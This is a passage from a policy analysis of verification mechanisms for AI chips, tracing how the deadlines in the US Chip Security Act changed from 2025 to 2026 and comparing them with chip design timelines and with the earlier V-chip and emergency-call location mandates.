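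So the first agreement would have to rely on other evidence. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews with staff could provide some assurance with little preparation. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would check its limits on training by tracking AI chips. The Institute for Progress expects that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers. Inspections and closures are unpleasant enough to give both sides a reason to replace them, and a hardware program could provide an alternative a year or two later. Petrie and colleagues add that even a few prototype machines could let states test AI models together before the hardware was widespread.

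### Work that can start before the emergency

*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* argues that the few people working on verification now should prepare tools that officials could use in the first weeks of the emergency and leave elaborate hardware for later, because money and talent will pour in once the emergency starts. It recommends work on attestation, chip tracking, satellite monitoring and inspection procedures.

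The argument is convincing for anything money can speed up, such as programming or building test clusters. It is much less convincing for silicon, because money can't add a circuit to chips that were sold while the work was delayed. In the same interview as Fist, Janet Egan of CNAS argues that governments don't need to agree on what to control before they develop the technology, as long as it is ready when they do agree.

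If a working group had already settled the specification and published a tested block, perhaps based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, the logic-only total would fall from 13–36 months to 11–27, saving two months in the best case and nine in the worst. The specification stage would disappear, and circuit design would take one to two months instead of two to five, because engineers would only have to connect the block and check the connections. A block that many people have already tried to break is also less likely to cause a respin. Somebody would have to keep the design up to date, since a block that suits this year's accelerators may not suit those of 2030.

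The Institute for Progress wants a public-private consortium to build a complete data center whose work outsiders can verify. Building one would expose problems that tests of single parts miss, such as a network monitor that slows down training. It would also give governments something to inspect before they had to rely on it. The institute compares such work to Project Vela, a US research program on detecting nuclear tests that began four years before the test-ban treaty, in 1959.

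Building dormant circuits into every new chip before an emergency would save the most time. CNAS notes that features needn't be used as soon as they are installed. If chipmakers had included the circuits for two years before the emergency, and capacity had doubled every nine months, about 84 percent of the world's AI computing power would already have them. Activating them would then take about as long as the firmware program, 4.5 to 17 months, or somewhat less if the code was ready. But the designers would have to guess correctly, years ahead, what a future agreement would need to measure.

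## Legal deadlines for location verification

Since May 2025, the US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters of advanced accelerators show that their chips have not gone to forbidden countries. The bill has changed several times, but no version has allowed enough time to design a new chip, so exporters would have to comply through software, firmware or checks that don't involve the chip.

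### How the deadlines changed

Huizenga, Foster and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on May 15, 2025, with four sponsors from each party. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Exporters would use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

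The original bill also required the department, within one year, to assess additional mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how a smuggled chip functions. Work counters and licenses would probably fit those descriptions. The department then had two years to require any mechanism it considered appropriate.

A July 15, 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the first deadline to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", so an exporter could comply without changing the chip. The draft listed periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, certifications by an American company that controls the chips, and timed location messages as acceptable methods. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods that established a chip's location with "significant confidence".

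The same draft dropped workload verification and changes to smuggled chips from the list of things to assess. Under a new clause, nothing in the bill would direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a hardware-based location mechanism. The draft seems to give the department two years for its assessment but still require the report on the results after one, presumably by mistake.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), kept the one-year deadline for the first requirement and the two-year deadline for the later assessment. But it changed "shall" to "may" in the provision on Commerce requiring additional mechanisms.

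On June 28, 2026, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would keep the one-year deadline and also require Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it plans to use and to publish proposed rules within 270 days.

| Version | First requirement | Accepted methods | Assessment of further mechanisms | Requiring those mechanisms |
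|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification on the chip | Within 1 year | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within 2 years of the assessment |
| July 2025 draft | 1 year | Audits, company certifications, timed messages, others | Apparently within 2 years | Same |
| March 2026 committee version | 1 year | Similar list | Within 2 years | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |
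| June 2026 amendment | 1 year, with proposed rules after 270 days | Similar list, with more organizations able to vouch for chips | Within 2 years, then annually for 3 years | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

### The defense authorization bill

Congress passes a defense authorization act almost every year, so lawmakers often attach bills to it that might not get a vote of their own. Huizenga had already tried to attach the Chip Security Act with a discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but the bill did not become law that year.

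The 2026 attempt had more support. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office, reported that senior senators would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill. The technology industry opposed all three, and the White House had not publicly stated a position.

The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, so its chair, Tim Scott, had a large say in whether the chip bills stayed in the defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report of December 3 that Scott had for the first time signaled support for a group of chip bills. Politico called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members wanted in the final package.

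The House text of that package, Rogers's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is stamped December 8. On that date, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Scott's endorsement made the act's inclusion in the package more likely but did not guarantee it or the June timetable. The dates below therefore assume that the June wording becomes law on December 31, 2026.

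### The deadlines and the chip calendar

The bill's deadlines apply to the Commerce Department, which has to issue rules before the requirement applies to exporters. If the department misses its deadlines, the requirement will be delayed.

The original 180-day deadline is only slightly longer than the five and a half months between tapeout and the first packaged samples. A year is enough time to ship a chip that has already taped out, but it is too late to add a circuit to that chip. Even the fastest crash program for a logic-only feature takes 13 months from the government's order to the first shipments.

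The table compares the June timetable with the assumed schedule for NVIDIA's Feynman and its successors.

| Step in the June amendment | Latest date | Stage in the Feynman example |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on planned mechanisms | July 29, 2027 | Engineers are laying out Feynman |
| Proposed rules | September 27, 2027 | Feynman is about to tape out |
| Final rules and first requirement | December 31, 2027 | Design freeze for a small feature in Feynman's successor |
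| First assessment of further mechanisms | December 31, 2028 | The same freeze for the next chip |
| Last date to require mechanisms from that assessment | December 31, 2030 | That chip has been shipping for four months |

If the final rules required a new location circuit, the rules would arrive just as engineers were about to freeze the design of Feynman's successor. The circuit would reach customers in August 2029 at the earliest, 20 months after the requirement began. If engineers missed the design freeze, it would not reach customers until August 2030.

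Developers could meet the one-year deadline with firmware, but only if they started early, because writing and reviewing the code might take about a year. A company that waited for the proposed rules would have 95 days before the final ones were due. NVIDIA has less to do because its Fleet Intelligence tool already reports locations. A smaller chipmaker without such a tool would probably have to rely on audits at first, if Commerce allowed it.

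The timetable for further mechanisms is more realistic for changes to silicon. Commerce can require a feature no later than 24 months after the assessment. A simple digital feature specified just in time for the freeze ships 20 months after the assessment, so it could meet that limit, but one that just misses the freeze ships after 32 months. A tamper mesh that needed another year of development would almost certainly be late. Because the 210-day report must also identify research that would make the mechanisms harder to defeat, chipmakers could use it to begin work more than a year before the first assessment of further mechanisms was due.

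The annual assessments continue until five years after enactment. If each assessment starts its own two-year limit, Commerce could impose a new mechanism as late as the end of 2033.

Meanwhile, exporters keep shipping chips that no location verification rule covers. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, the stock of chips sold before the requirement is about 60 percent larger with a one-year deadline than with a 180-day one. The delay in Congress has mattered more, because capacity would have grown about 4.5-fold at that rate between the bill's introduction and the end of 2026. The requirement doesn't seem to apply to chips already abroad unless someone re-exports them or transfers them within the same country.

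### What the accepted evidence would prove

The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible at enactment, so Commerce can't use it to demand technology that companies haven't invented yet. This makes the deadline achievable, but the quality of the evidence depends on which existing method the department chooses.

An audit shows only that the chips were in the building on the day of the visit. In CNAS's Malaysian case, the smuggler shipped the chips to China afterward. With one visit a year, an inspector would discover missing chips an average of six months after they left. A smuggler who knew the date might also bring them back or borrow replacements. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors also visit at random or on very short notice. Commerce could correct this in its rules without another vote in Congress.

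A company's statement about its chips is more reliable the more control it has over them. Google can reasonably vouch for TPUs in a foreign data center it runs, because its staff would notice if thousands disappeared. A reseller that handed over the chips months ago knows much less. The June amendment requires an American company to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. It also lets Commerce accept statements from any other organization it considers reliable, but doesn't clearly require those organizations to certify the same control.

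Timed messages can provide stronger evidence if the accelerator itself authenticates each reply, and a server can send them every day. The June text calls for "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms" but leaves the meaning of "secure" to the rules.

The requirement has also become easier to meet. The July 2025 draft required the methods to verify a chip's location. The June 2026 amendment requires them to show that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce names. A timed reply that ruled out those countries would be enough, even if it didn't give the chip's exact location.

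Descriptions of the bill can omit these differences. In a statement on Capitol Releases, John Moolenaar, chair of the House's select committee on China, said that the bill would implement location verification. But under the committee's version, as summarized in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters might instead use audits or legal attestations, which are statements signed by people and don't involve a chip's keys.

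The June amendment allows Commerce to set different requirements for different regions and companies. A sensible rule would accept statements from large American cloud companies in low-risk countries, but require little-known buyers near China to provide signed replies and undergo surprise visits. If Commerce accepted a yearly audit from everyone, it would meet the legal deadline but rely on evidence that has already failed in at least one reported case.

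The bill would do little for a treaty because the amendment excludes chips in the United States, and a location check can't show what a chip is computing. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes, but it doesn't clearly forbid Commerce from choosing one later. A tamper sensor isn't a location mechanism, so Commerce might have more freedom to require it as an enhancement.

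### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA's own representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review.

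Foster, who cosponsors the bill, acknowledged that NVIDIA never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. Still, the account is easy to believe because NVIDIA already has its own location tool.

The association is wrong if "infeasible" means that engineers can't estimate a GPU's location from network delay. But it may have meant something more demanding, since NVIDIA can have a working tool for cooperative customers even if nobody has built a system that covers every American chipmaker and withstands dishonest owners. The association is probably right if it meant that a company without its own tool can't deliver a well-tested and secure one within 180 days, although only an early version of the bill set that deadline.

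The later texts also give the industry much of what it wanted. In July 2025, trade groups had asked for a review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. Under the June amendment, Congress would legislate first, but Commerce would then have 210 days to consult chipmakers and other experts, compare costs and recommend technically feasible mechanisms. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and the department's other export-control powers had not solved the problem, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

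The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a separate objection, that location verification would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that American chips power, including those of allied countries. That worry is reasonable for any code that exchanges messages with outside servers. But the June amendment can't be read to direct Commerce to require kill switches or anything else that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity, and Commerce can accept audits where extra code would be too risky.

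The amendment lets Commerce keep a record of where every covered chip abroad is and who uses it. A less discussed danger is that a foreign intelligence service would want that record, however secure the chips are. But Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help inspectors verify a treaty. Both concerns are legitimate. A treaty register would need much the same information, so Commerce would have to protect the record well from the start.

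Rehman, who has no legal background, thinks the main problem is that the deadlines are too long. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, and assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines. Rehman also notes that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

That is a good argument for the first requirement, because most of the year goes to assessment, consultation and rulemaking, and engineers could write and test the firmware during the same months. Commerce could also issue an early rule for the riskiest destinations, based on tools that already exist. The argument is weaker for new hardware, because a shorter legal deadline can't make a factory process wafers faster. Publishing the specification before the next design freeze would help more.

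The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, because Commerce would need ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. The office doesn't count new conditions on export licenses as mandates on private companies, so its estimate leaves out what chipmakers would spend to build and run a location system.

### Two older mandates

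Federal law has required new functions in consumer electronics before. In 1996, Congress ordered television makers to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programs by rating. That same year, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered mobile phone companies to locate callers to 911, the US emergency number.

| | V-chip | Location of emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Law or order | February 1996 | June 1996 |
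| First deadline | FCC proposal: half of models by July 1998, the rest by July 1999 | October 2001 for a caller's coordinates |
| Extension | Half of models by July 1999, the rest by January 2000 | Separate schedules for large companies, with 95 percent of customers' phones due by the end of 2005 for those using GPS phones |
| Result | In all new sets of 13 inches or more from January 2000 | Three companies missed the 2005 date, and work on indoor accuracy continued into the 2020s |

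The V-chip is more like a firmware feature than its name suggests. Broadcasters sent each program's rating in the same hidden part of the television signal as closed captions. Televisions with screens of 13 inches or more had been required to include a caption decoder since 1993, so manufacturers could build on circuits they already had.

Even so, it took 47 months after the law passed for all new sets to have the function. The law didn't allow a compliance date earlier than two years after enactment. Broadcasters also had to create a rating system, which they revised in 1997 after critics complained that it didn't show whether a program contained violence or sex. The FCC approved the ratings and the technical rules in March 1998. Manufacturers therefore had no final specification for the first 25 months, and they needed another 22 to cover every model.

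The June amendment gives Commerce nine months to publish proposed rules and another three to finish them. That schedule is possible if the rules rely on audits or an existing software tool. It looks optimistic if Commerce wants one technical standard that works for every chipmaker, especially since the standard, unlike the V-chip in televisions, would have to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and government support.

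The V-chip spread slowly because the rule applied only to new televisions and families kept their old ones for years. In 2001, the Kaiser Family Foundation found that about 40 percent of American parents had a set with a V-chip and only 7 percent used it. AI computing capacity grows much faster than the number of televisions ever did, so a feature in every new accelerator would spread sooner.

The emergency-call rules are the closer comparison because they required a device to establish its location. In its 1996 order, the FCC gave phone companies until April 1998 to pass on the caller's number and the location of the nearest antenna, which needed no new phones. It gave them until October 2001 to provide coordinates accurate to 125 meters in two-thirds of cases. The industry therefore had more than five years to provide coordinates, compared with one year in the Chip Security Act.

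Some phone companies planned to calculate a phone's position from their antennas, and others wanted to put GPS receivers in the phones. The FCC changed its accuracy rules in 1999 to allow both methods, and in 2000 it set a new schedule for companies that chose GPS phones. In October 2001, it gave several large companies their own schedules because suitable equipment still wasn't ready.

The FCC required companies using GPS phones to have 95 percent of their customers on such phones by December 31, 2005, more than four years after sales were due to begin. Sprint Nextel, Alltel and U.S. Cellular missed that date, and in August 2007 the FCC proposed fining them about $3 million in total. Nextel told the FCC that part of its delay came from a 2004 software fault that disabled the location function in millions of phones it had already sold. A similar fault in accelerators would make law-abiding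 owners appear to be smuggling chips.

The early rules worked best for callers outdoors, so in 2015 the FCC set new accuracy targets for indoor calls, including targets for a caller's height above the ground. The three largest companies missed an April 2021 deadline for height information and settled with the FCC that June. Commerce could likewise start with a loose location standard for chips and tighten it as it discovers how people evade it.

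Local emergency call centers were often unprepared too. Phone companies did not have to send callers' coordinates until a center had asked for them and could use them, and many centers lacked the equipment or the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that only 18 percent of call centers were receiving coordinates in October 2003, two years after the original deadline.

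Commerce could have the same difficulty. Suppose its rules cover 1 million exported chips and one in 1,000 fails its location check each month because of a network fault, a repair or a theft. The department would have 1,000 cases a month to investigate. If the ten additional employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate did nothing else, each would have 100 cases a month, some in countries where an American official needs permission to visit.
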